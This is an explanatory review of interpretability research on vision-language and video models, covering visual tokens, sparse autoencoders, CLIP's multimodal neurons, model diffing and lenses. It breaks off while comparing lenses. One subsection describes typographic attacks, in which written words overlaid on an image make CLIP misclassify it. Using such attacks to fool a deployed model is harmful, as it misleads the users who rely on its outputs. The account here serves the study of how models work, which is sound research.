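# Interpreting AI models that process images, language and time

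## How these models are built and what it means to read them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. For example, it can take a photograph and a question about it and answer in ordinary sentences. Video language models take a sequence of frames instead of a single image, and vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what the numbers inside these networks represent and which of them affect the output. The alternative is behavioural testing, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs.

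Researchers developed most of the field's tools on text-only models, where someone examining the numbers at a given position can at least start from the input word at that position. Image patches have no words attached to them. Video is harder still because much of its meaning lies in the changes between frames.

### From pixels to visual tokens

Most vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a language model, and a small connector between them. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the common design, and *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) reports that open models with around eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) have converged on it.

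The encoder cuts an image into small squares called patches and computes a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, for each patch. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, uses images of 896 by 896 pixels and patches of 14 by 14. This gives a 64 by 64 grid, so the encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors. The encoder passes information between patches in all directions, so the vector for a patch of sky above a harbour may carry information about the harbour. A vector's position in the grid is therefore only a rough guide to its content.

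Many image encoders learn from text before developers attach them to a language model. The widely used CLIP and SigLIP encoders learned from images paired with text, whereas DINOv2, another common choice, learned from images alone.

The connector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of the size the language model expects. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write this as pᵢ = proj(vᵢ), where vᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i and pᵢ is the converted one. In some models, proj is a single matrix multiplication, and in others it is a network of only two or three layers.

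Most designs also reduce the number of vectors before they reach the language model. Gemma 3 averages its 64 by 64 grid down to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 vectors per image. Molmo2 merges patches in 2 by 2 windows for still images and in 3 by 3 windows for video frames, where vectors add up faster. Another kind of connector, the resampler, has a fixed number of learned slots and fills each with a mixture of patch vectors. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) lists models that use 64, 256 and 545 vectors per frame. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that more vectors preserve finer detail but take up memory and context, while stronger compression can erase small objects and brief events. Neither the language model nor a researcher who inspects it later can recover detail that the connector averages away.

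The connector outputs vectors called visual tokens. A text token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, and the model looks up its vector in a table. Visual tokens aren't restricted to the vectors in that table, so they can lie anywhere in the same space, near the vector for some word or far from all of them.

### One sequence under causal attention

The language model receives visual and text tokens as one row of vectors. With n visual tokens and m text tokens, the joined sequence is

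x = [p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, e₁, e₂, …, eₘ]

where the e's are the vectors from the vocabulary table. In Qwen 2.5 VL, a widely used open model, the patch vectors go into the language model's context just as the embedding of any other token would, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it in its account of the architecture.

*Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) studies a video model that takes 8 frames at 144 tokens each, for a total of 1,152 visual tokens. If the question that follows has 20 text tokens, more than 98% of the sequence's 1,172 positions are visual.

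The tokens sit in one flat row, so the model needs some way to mark which frame each one came from. Some models use position codes with a separate index for time. Others, including Molmo2, insert each frame's time as text between the frames. Neither method helps with moments the model never received. According to *LLaVA-OneVision-2*, the usual practice is to take 8 to 32 evenly spaced frames and discard the rest. Eight frames from a ten-minute recording is one every 75 seconds, and if an event falls between two of them, it is missing from the model's input and no tool can find it there.

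The language model passes the row through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention is the step that moves information from one position to another. Every position computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Kim and colleagues write it as

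Attention(q, k, v) = softmax(qkᵀ / √d + M) v

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. M is the causal mask. It is zero for a position's links to itself and to earlier positions, and minus infinity for its links to later ones. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so no position can take in anything from a position after it. Language models have this restriction because they generate text one token at a time, and the later tokens do not exist yet.

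In a video, tokens in the third frame can therefore draw on the first two frames but not on the fourth. Because the question comes after the video, no visual token can draw on it, and the numbers at the visual positions are the same whether the user asks about the colour of a mug or the order of events. The model can select what is relevant to the question only at the text positions, which can draw on the frames. Only the last position has access to the whole input, and the model computes the first word of its answer there.

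Some models relax the mask. Clark and colleagues let image tokens attend forward to one another, even across frames, and found that this can improve performance. In such a model, the tokens of an early frame may contain information about a later one.

### Departures from the usual design

Some models keep visual information out of the text sequence. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) describes a language model with 40 layers, 8 of which are cross-attention layers that let text positions attend to the visual features. The text sequence holds only a placeholder for each frame, so it contains no visual tokens for a method to trace from layer to layer.

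Other models, such as Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, have no encoder and feed pixels and sound more or less directly into the language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that the early layers of both models act as implicit encoders. These layers processed images and audio largely independently of the other inputs, and the models were equally accurate on reasoning tasks when the researchers kept the modalities apart throughout those layers.

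*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from matched models trained with and without an encoder. In the models without one, the vectors for image patches changed much earlier in the stack of layers. During training, these models' loss on multimodal data fell slowly and then dropped sharply. Across that drop, one layer's attention to visual tokens in an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 0.217 to 0.645. The researchers hypothesize that visual tokens attract little attention at first because they are useless, which in turn slows their learning. A stage of visual processing seems to appear even when designers don't build a separate part for it, though its boundary is then harder to locate.

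Models also differ in which parts their developers train, which is easy to overlook when comparing results. In most of their experiments, Krojer and colleagues train only the connector and keep the encoder and language model frozen. Of the models that Wu and colleagues survey, Video-ChatGPT was trained the same way, Video-LLaVA had its language model trained as well, and VideoLLaMA3 had all three parts trained. If the language model is frozen, any resemblance between a visual token and a word must come from the encoder and the connector, because the language model has not adapted to images.

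### Layers, activations and features

Activations are the numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Nearly all these models are built on transformers, in which each position has one vector that every layer adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector after a layer as the sum of the vector before it, what attention brought in from other positions, and the output of a small network that works on each position separately. Because layers add to the vector rather than overwrite it, information can persist through many layers, even if no later layer needs it.

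The video model of Kim and colleagues has 32 layers, each of which computes one vector per position. With 1,172 positions, that makes 37,504 vectors for a single short question. Each vector is thousands of numbers long, and reading the model means saying what the vectors represent.

Researchers call a single number inside a model a neuron. Early work found neurons with a clear meaning, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. One might be active for striped fabric, the letter K and photographs taken at dusk, and an observer could not tell from its value alone which of them is present. This limits the obvious approach of interpreting one neuron at a time.

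A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. For example, a network that has only two numbers to record three properties can assign each property a direction in the plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart. Each number then varies with at least two of the properties, because at most one of the three directions can be at right angles to a given axis. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so the properties interfere only a little. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work showing that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each property to have its own.

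Most researchers have moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that responds to one recognisable property, and its strength in a given activation is the length of the activation's projection onto that direction. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour connected with the property. Much of the literature does not require this, which is one reason "interpretable features" can mean rather different things in different papers.

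### Three meanings of "legible"

A researcher might make three distinct claims about a representation. It is nameable if a person can say what the unit responds to, extractable if a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) can recover the information, and used if the model relies on the information to produce its answer.

A model can contain information that a researcher can name and extract but that does not determine its answer. In an invented example, a researcher shows a vision-language model pictures of bananas in unnatural colours and asks what colour the banana is. One direction in the middle layers is strong for blue patches and weak for all others, so the researcher can name it. A probe trained on the same activations recovers the colour shown in 97 of 100 new pictures. Yet the model answers "yellow" to every picture. When the researcher changes the activations so that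 the probe's output changes from blue to green, the answer is still "yellow". The answer appears to come from the association between bananas and yellow that the language model learned from text.

Here the wrong answer shows that the model was ignoring the picture. If all the bananas had been yellow, every answer would have been correct, and neither the named direction nor the accurate probe would have revealed this.

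Real models seem to fail in this way too. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports a finding by Liu and colleagues, called "seeing but not believing", that a model may register the relevant visual cue internally but not fully use it in its decision.

Barez and colleagues also point out that a network may work with concepts for which people have no word, so a representation can be important to the answer even if it is hard to name. Whether a model uses a representation depends on the question too. A model that ignores colour when asked about a banana may well rely on it when asked which of two cars is red, so testing it on the first question doesn't show whether it uses colour to answer the second.

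Showing that a model uses a piece of information is hard because it requires an intervention, and interventions can mislead. If removing the information leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not use it, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

### The families of tools

Probes test whether a simple classifier can recover a chosen property, such as an object's colour, from the activations. A lens translates an activation into words by comparing it with the language model's vectors for text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large set. Researchers can then inspect those features instead of neurons. Attention knockout blocks chosen attention links during a run, such as all those from the frames to the question, to see how much the answer depends on them. Steering changes activations along a chosen direction to see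 whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

Lenses and sparse autoencoders mainly help with naming, and probes with extraction. Knockout and steering provide evidence about use, because researchers change the computation and observe the result. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) similarly separate passive diagnosis from active intervention. They conclude that tools made for language models carry over to images with moderate adjustments, but that translating visual vectors into terms people can understand is a new problem. For example, a lens can return only the words or phrases in its reference set. When it returns nothing sensible for a patch of an image, the patch may have no meaning in the model, or it may have a meaning that the reference set does not cover.

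## Features that respond to both images and words

Many image encoders learn from captions, so language can shape their visual representations before any language model is involved. The best-known early evidence came from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. Researchers found single neurons in CLIP that respond to photos of a thing, drawings of it and its written name.

### How CLIP learns from captions

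In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its own caption, and away from the vectors for other captions.

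Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j (the cosine of the angle between their vectors), multiplied by a learned scale. The loss for image i is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

which is small when the true pair scores far above the others. Training also computes the same quantity for each caption against all the images, and minimises the average of the two. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make a network predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. Picking out the right caption was about four times as efficient as even a simplified version of that task, which ignored word order.

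The finished model can sort images into categories without further training. A user converts the category names into vectors and chooses the category whose vector is closest to the image's.

Images can have similar vectors under this objective without looking alike. An actor in a Spider-Man costume and a page from the comic look quite different, but their captions probably both mention Spider-Man, so training pulls the two image vectors closer together.

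### The Spider-Man neuron

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues looked for the effects of this training in single neurons near the end of CLIP's image network. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most and generated new ones by adjusting pixels step by step to raise its activation. They also tested the neurons on pictures of English words.

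One neuron in CLIP responded strongly to people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and images of the word "spider". By contrast, a neuron for people in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responded to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text. The researchers examined only the image side of CLIP, so "text" here means words visible in the picture.

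To see how common such neurons were, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 from the same layer. They could interpret 76%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each recognisable, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%.

Many of the interpretable neurons represented something closer to a topic than an object. Goh and colleagues found a Donald Trump neuron in every CLIP model they studied, and labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron also responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. They compare such neurons to the topic features found in language models, and suggest that vision becomes more abstract through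 its connection to language.

### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, an attacker can activate it with either one. In what they call a typographic attack, Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat. CLIP then gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

OpenAI describes a finance neuron in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron. Handwritten words in ordinary photographs often fooled the model too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) attributes CLIP's reading ability to captions that repeat words visible in the image. For example, if a caption names the shop in a photograph, CLIP can easily match the caption to the photograph by reading the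 shop's sign.

The attack is some evidence that the neurons affect the output, because researchers predicted a mistake from what a neuron responds to and then produced it. Changing the neuron directly would be stronger evidence, since writing on an image may activate many other neurons too. The attack also shows that a neuron's label can be accurate but incomplete. Someone who had tested the finance neuron only on photographs might have called it a piggy-bank detector and missed the model's vulnerability to writing.

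### From neurons to sparse features

CLIP could often recognise that a photograph showed San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They also couldn't break the concept down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay along a direction in activation space, or in something more complicated. Most of the people CLIP recognises don't have their own neuron either.

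Researchers now usually search for such directions with sparse autoencoders. The method is still developing, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June, describe a new variant. A sparse autoencoder has its own small encoder and decoder, which are separate from the image encoder. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature i:

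fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ is a learned number, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i and c is a learned constant vector. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Another common design, TopK, keeps only the K strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

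The earlier case of three properties stored in two numbers shows why sparsity matters. The directions are d₁ = (1, 0) for striped fabric, d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for the letter K, and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for dusk. A picture containing a K at strength 2 gives x = (−1, 1.73). If each wᵢ equals dᵢ and there are no offsets, the encoder computes −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then returns 2d₂, which equals x.

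The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would rebuild x equally well, but they would wrongly indicate stripes and dusk. With λ = 0.1, their penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, compared with 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the correct strengths, so training favours the correct strengths.

The same autoencoder does worse when properties occur together. Stripes at strength 1 and a K at strength 2 give x = (0, 1.73), and the encoder returns 0, 1.5 and 0. It misses the stripes and underestimates the K. Sparse autoencoders therefore depend on most properties being absent from most inputs.

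### Scoring whether a feature has one meaning

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder. They then used DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, to measure whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other.

For images n and m, let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity of their DINOv2 vectors. Let aₙ be the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

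MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but the text describes a weighted average. Only a weighted average could plausibly produce the scores near 1 the paper reports.

In an invented example, two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and a photograph of a ruler has a similarity of 0.1 to each. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the parrots and 0.1 on the ruler scores about 0.75. A feature that responds equally to all three photographs scores about 0.37.

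Pach and colleagues compared the score with the judgments of 71 people, who answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, little better than chance, when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

The best raw neuron in each layer examined scored 0.01. The best feature from an autoencoder with no more units than the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and design. With 64 times as many units, the best score was 1.00. These figures describe only the best units, but in CLIP's last layer about 90% of the features from a same-width autoencoder also scored higher than the original neurons.

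The size of the gap is partly due to how the score works. A raw neuron usually has some activation on every image, so after rescaling, thousands of unrelated pairs count towards its average. A sparse feature is zero on most images, so pairs that include those images drop out of its average. A raw neuron could therefore score poorly even if its strongest images had a clear theme. This may help explain why the result looks so different from the 76% that Goh and colleagues found by inspection. They also studied a different version of CLIP.

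Greater sparsity can make features easier to interpret while describing less of the model. With one active feature per image, the features had more consistent meanings, but the autoencoder reproduced only 31.3% of the variance in the activations. It reproduced 66.8% with 20 active features and 74.9% with 50.

### Changing what the language model receives

Pach and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature in the image encoder affects a connected language model. They inserted a sparse autoencoder after the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, and set one feature to a chosen value at every image position. They left the language model unchanged.

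In one test, researchers gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased a feature associated with pencils, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually became entirely about them. Another test used an image of a cutting board with knives and strawberries. As the researchers lowered the knife feature, the model first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the strawberries.

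In a broader test, they asked for a one-word description and used CLIP to compare the answer with the images that most activated the feature. Setting the feature to 100 raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259 for a white image and from 0.211 to 0.263 for ordinary photographs. Random pairs of images and category names averaged 0.185 and correct pairs averaged 0.283, so steering raised similarity by about half the difference between random and correct pairs.

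This shows that the language model can respond to the features. It's weaker evidence that the model relies on them for ordinary images, because such a large change may push the activations outside their usual range. The suppression tests examine this more directly, but the paper illustrates them with only a few pictures.

### Image features, text features and shared features

CLIP's image and text vectors share a space, so one autoencoder can process both. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, used this to measure whether a feature belongs mainly to images or to text. Their modality dominance score for feature k is

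R(k) = average of Iₖ / (Iₖ + Tₖ)

where Iₖ is the feature's activation on an image and Tₖ is its activation on the matching caption. A score near 1 means that the feature responds mainly to images, and a score near 0 means that it responds mainly to text.

They divided the features into three classes:

- **Image-dominant features** score more than one standard deviation above the mean. One responded to repeated patterns of various shapes and colours, and another to objects that were partly ocean blue.
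- **Text-dominant features** score more than one standard deviation below the mean. One responded to captions about happy couples, and another to emphatic language, including "terrifying" and exclamation marks.
- **Cross-modal features** lie in between. One responded to people taking part in activities, and another to outdoor scenes.

Yan and colleagues report that most features are cross-modal, but their cut-offs make this result likely in advance. They count a feature as cross-modal if its value lies within one standard deviation of the mean, as about 68% of values do in a bell-shaped distribution. The proportion of cross-modal features is therefore poor evidence of how much CLIP shares between images and words.

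Experiments that removed features give some support to the image-dominant and text-dominant classes. When the model classified people in images by gender, the average probability of the original label was 0.834. It fell to 0.785 without the image-dominant features and to 0.828 without the text-dominant ones. Removing random features lowered it to 0.815, so the specific effect of the image-dominant features was modest. For text inputs, removing text-dominant features lowered the probability from 0.709 to 0.639, while removing image-dominant features had no effect.

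Yan and colleagues used a different consistency score, which compares a feature's strongest examples with random ones. A sparse autoencoder raised CLIP's score on images only from 0.113 to 0.120 and lowered its score on text from 0.451 to 0.244. A small network with non-negative outputs, trained on a matching task like CLIP's, did better on both, scoring 0.161 on images and 0.592 on text. How much sparse features improve on CLIP's original ones seems to depend heavily on the measure.

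### Text features that respond to pictures

Features that respond to both pictures and words also occur inside language models. Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The researchers trained the autoencoders only on text, but some features also responded to relevant images. For example, one feature responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages.

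The result shows that Claude 3 Sonnet represents some pictures and descriptions along a shared direction, and that a researcher can find this direction without using any pictures. It doesn't show that Claude learned to recognise the bridge from text alone, because the model itself accepts images, although the autoencoder was trained without them. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

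Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2025) examined features that respond to drawings written as text, either in keyboard characters or in SVG, a format that describes shapes in code. It called these "visual features", though the model received no pixels. The same feature was active for the eyes in both kinds of drawing and for prose about eyes.

The feature's activation depended on context. An "@" activated it only when earlier lines had suggested a face, and a circle in SVG activated it only when it came after the code for the face's outline. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the outline, the activation disappeared. This fits the model's causal mask, which lets it use only earlier text when processing each token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, lowering a feature that normally leads to the word "smile" made the model draw a frowning face. Anthropic presents this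 work as preliminary. It is evidence that features can carry over between formats, but it doesn't show how a model represents photographs.

### What changes when a language model learns to see

Most vision-language models begin with a language model trained only on text, so researchers can compare its features before and after it learns to use images. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method for this called MMDiff and applied it to three open models built on different language models.

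The researchers start with a published sparse autoencoder for the original language model and continue training it on activations from the vision-language version, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Because the retrained autoencoder starts as a copy of the published one, feature 387 in one should correspond to feature 387 in the other. The researchers can then measure how far that feature's direction has rotated.

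The autoencoder was trained only on activations at text positions, which receive information from the image through attention but remain close to the original language model's activations. The results therefore describe how vision changes the processing of text, but do not show what happens at the visual tokens.

Batra and colleagues counted a feature as adapted if its rotation was among the largest 25% and it was active during visual question answering. They then removed individual features linked to spatial relations and measured accuracy on questions about those relations.

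| Model | Features counted as adapted | Average accuracy change after removing a top spatial feature |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | about 5% | −10.1 points |
| PaliGemma 2 | about 20% | −12.3 points |
| InternVL3.5-2B | about 13% | −14.6 points |

The shares in the middle column can't exceed 25% because the researchers chose that cut-off. According to an article by the Chinese technology outlet 科技行者 (2026), *给多模态大模型做一次"脑部CT"*, the paper also includes a separate matching test on PaliGemma 2, in which 96.41% of features stayed the same, 3.36% rotated and 0.23% were new. So either about 20% or less than 4% of features changed in this one model, depending on the definition. The smaller figure agrees better with earlier work on text models, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites as evidence that further training leaves most features intact.

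The removal tests are more informative than the counts. Removing one PaliGemma 2 feature linked to "right side of" lowered accuracy by 30.62 points on the relevant questions, but barely affected general visual question answering. Removing random features lowered spatial accuracy by only 0.5 points. The researchers tested each feature on the kinds of examples that activated it most, so the effect on spatial questions in general is probably smaller.

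The same removals had about a third as much effect, on average, in an earlier version of PaliGemma 2 that already accepted images but had not gone through its final stage of training on instructions. Removing the "right side of" feature caused a drop of only 2.08 points. These features seem to have gained most of their influence on spatial answers during that final stage, not when the model first began accepting images.

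Whether the researchers found such features depended on how they searched. When they selected features only for being more active on spatial questions, removing those features lowered spatial accuracy by 15.1 points and general accuracy by 25.9 points, so the features were important to the whole model. The search also failed with a new autoencoder trained from scratch on LLaVA-MORE. Its ten highest-ranked spatial features were active on every test example, and removing them had almost no effect. The autoencoder may still have contained useful spatial features that the ranking method missed.

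Simpler methods may be enough for some comparisons between models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that having a language model describe differences in behaviour can compete with methods based on sparse autoencoders. But the tests by Batra and colleagues required a direction to remove, which a description of behaviour can't identify.

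### Are encoders trained without text harder to read?

These results might suggest that language makes visual representations easier to interpret. The most direct test would be to train two encoders on the same images, one with captions and one without, and compare their features using the same method. The studies of CLIP features don't make this comparison, because all the models they examined learned from text. Pach and colleagues examined CLIP and SigLIP, while Yan and colleagues examined CLIP and a variant called DeCLIP.

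Indirect evidence suggests that a model can learn to organise images in ways people recognise without learning from language. Before CLIP, researchers had found neurons for colours, edges and objects in image classifiers, but those classifiers learned from category labels, which are a limited form of language. DINOv2 learned without labels or captions. The monosemanticity score uses DINOv2 to measure how similar images are, and it agreed with people 79% of the time. This result concerns DINOv2's image vectors as a whole, so its individual features could still be hard to interpret.

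Language makes features easier to name. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so a researcher can compare a direction in its output with the vectors for thousands of candidate words. DINOv2 has no text vectors, so someone has to look at the images and think of a description.

Captions can also make a feature's images look less alike. Yan and colleagues' feature for emphatic language was active for images with no obvious visual theme. The Spider-Man neuron responds to a costume, an animal and a printed word. A score based on visual similarity would rate these features poorly, even if a person could describe each in one phrase. Using DINOv2 to compare CLIP's features with its own would therefore favour DINOv2.

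DeCLIP provides a little evidence on the other side. Its training adds image-only and text-only tasks to CLIP's matching task, yet its features scored 0.058 for consistency on images, compared with CLIP's 0.113. The image-only tasks didn't make the features more consistent in this case, although a comparison of two models can't isolate the reason. Krojer and colleagues approached the question through a language model, connecting DINOv2 to it and looking for words that matched the visual tokens.

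The evidence so far suggests that captions make visual features more abstract and easier to name. It is not yet known whether captions also make each feature more likely to have a single meaning.

### Are the published features a biased sample?

The Spider-Man neuron and the Golden Gate Bridge feature became well known partly because they are easy to describe. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their opening examples because they were straightforward to interpret. If most features are harder to understand, such examples are misleading.

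Selective examples can't explain the whole advantage of features over neurons, because the advantage also appeared when 100 random features were compared with 100 random neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The explanations led to significantly better predictions for the features. Most features also weren't just copies of neurons, since for 82% of those tested, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

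A random sample of features can still misrepresent the model, because it leaves out anything the autoencoder failed to learn. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. Concepts that were rare in the training data were less likely to have a feature. The autoencoders also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. If rare or unfamiliar concepts are concentrated in that unexplained part, even a random sample of features makes the model look easier to interpret than it is.

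Labels based on a feature's strongest examples may also fail to describe its weaker activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the input has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that features become less specific at lower activations, but they argue that the strongest activations influence behaviour most. They had more difficulty measuring the opposite error, in which the concept is present but the feature stays inactive.

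Labelling may be especially unreliable for visual features. One of Yan and colleagues' image-dominant features responded to repeated patterns that are easy to see but hard to describe. An automated method that depends on short descriptions will tend to score such a feature low, even if the model relies on it.

Removal tests avoid this problem because measuring a feature's effect doesn't require naming the feature. But Batra and colleagues applied them only to features they had selected for spatial questions, reading text in images, and unsafe requests. A feature used for something they had not thought to test would not have appeared in their results.

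## Translating visual tokens into words inside the language model

A lens avoids most of the training and labelling that a sparse autoencoder needs, because it compares activations with vectors that already stand for words or phrases. Researchers can apply a lens to every patch at every layer, and many have done so to find out at which layer a patch starts to resemble a word. Their answers have varied widely, largely because different lenses use different vectors.

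### Four lenses

Krojer and colleagues describe lenses as a single procedure with interchangeable parts. Let h be the activation at a visual token's position in some layer. The lens has a list of descriptions, and each description j has a reference vector rⱼ. It computes a score sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ) for each and returns the highest-scoring descriptions, usually five.

The embedding lens takes its reference vectors from the table that turns text tokens into vectors at the language model's input. The score for word w is

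s(w) = cos(h, e_w)

where e_w is the table's vector for w. This is a natural place to look, because the connector sends visual tokens into the same space.

The logit lens starts from the other end of the model. After the last layer, a language model uses a second table, the unembedding matrix, which has a vector u_w for each word in the vocabulary. The dot product of u_w with the last layer's activation gives the word's logit, which is its score as the next word. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an activation from an earlier layer:

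s(w) = u_w · h

Both lenses can return only entries in the model's vocabulary, many of which are fragments of words. "Belfry", for example, is split into "b", "elf" and "ry".

LatentLens, which Krojer and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compares visual tokens with words in context. The researchers ran about three million short captions through the language model and stored the activations of individual words at eight layers. The score is

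s(j, t, m) = cos(h, r_{j,t,m})

where r_{j,t,m} is the activation at layer m for word t of caption j. The lens returns the caption with the matching word marked, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". Because of the causal mask, the stored vector for "clocks" reflects the words before it and nothing after it. The layer m doesn't have to be the layer that h came from.

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens for text models in 2026. It allows for the fact that later layers will transform h before the model produces any words. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final activation changes as one number in h changes. The lens uses an average of these tables over many inputs and positions,

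J = average of Σ_{q≥p} ∂h_final,q / ∂h_p

where p is the position of the activation and q runs over that position and all later ones. It then carries each word's output vector back to the earlier layer:

v_w = Jᵀu_w,  s(w) = v_w · h

The vector v_w is the direction in which a small change to h raises the score of word w fastest, on average. This approximates the remaining layers to first order, as a linear map, although they are actually nonlinear and their effect varies with the input.

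An invented example with two-number activations shows how the lenses can disagree. A visual token covers part of a dog on a lawn, and its activation at an early layer is h = (2, 1). Each lens can output either "dog" or "grass".

| Lens | Vector for "dog" | Vector for "grass" | Score for "dog" | Score for "grass" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | −0.32 | 0.32 | grass |
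| Logit lens | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | grass |
| LatentLens | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.99 | 0.71 | dog |
| Jacobian lens | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 2 | −1 | dog |

The logit lens score for "grass" is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. The LatentLens score for "dog" is the dot product, 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, √10 × √5, which gives 0.99.

For the Jacobian lens, suppose the remaining layers on average rotate every vector a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The activation h then reaches the last layer as (−1, 2). Its dot products with the output vectors (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 0) for "grass" are 2 and −1. Rotating the output vectors back a quarter turn gives (1, 0) and (0, −1), whose dot products with the original h are also 2 and −1. The logit lens leaves out this rotation, so it wrongly returns "grass".

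### How many visual tokens resemble words

To compare the first three lenses, Krojer and colleagues connected each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) to each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B). They trained only the connectors, using detailed captions. They also tested six existing models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, for a total of 15 models.

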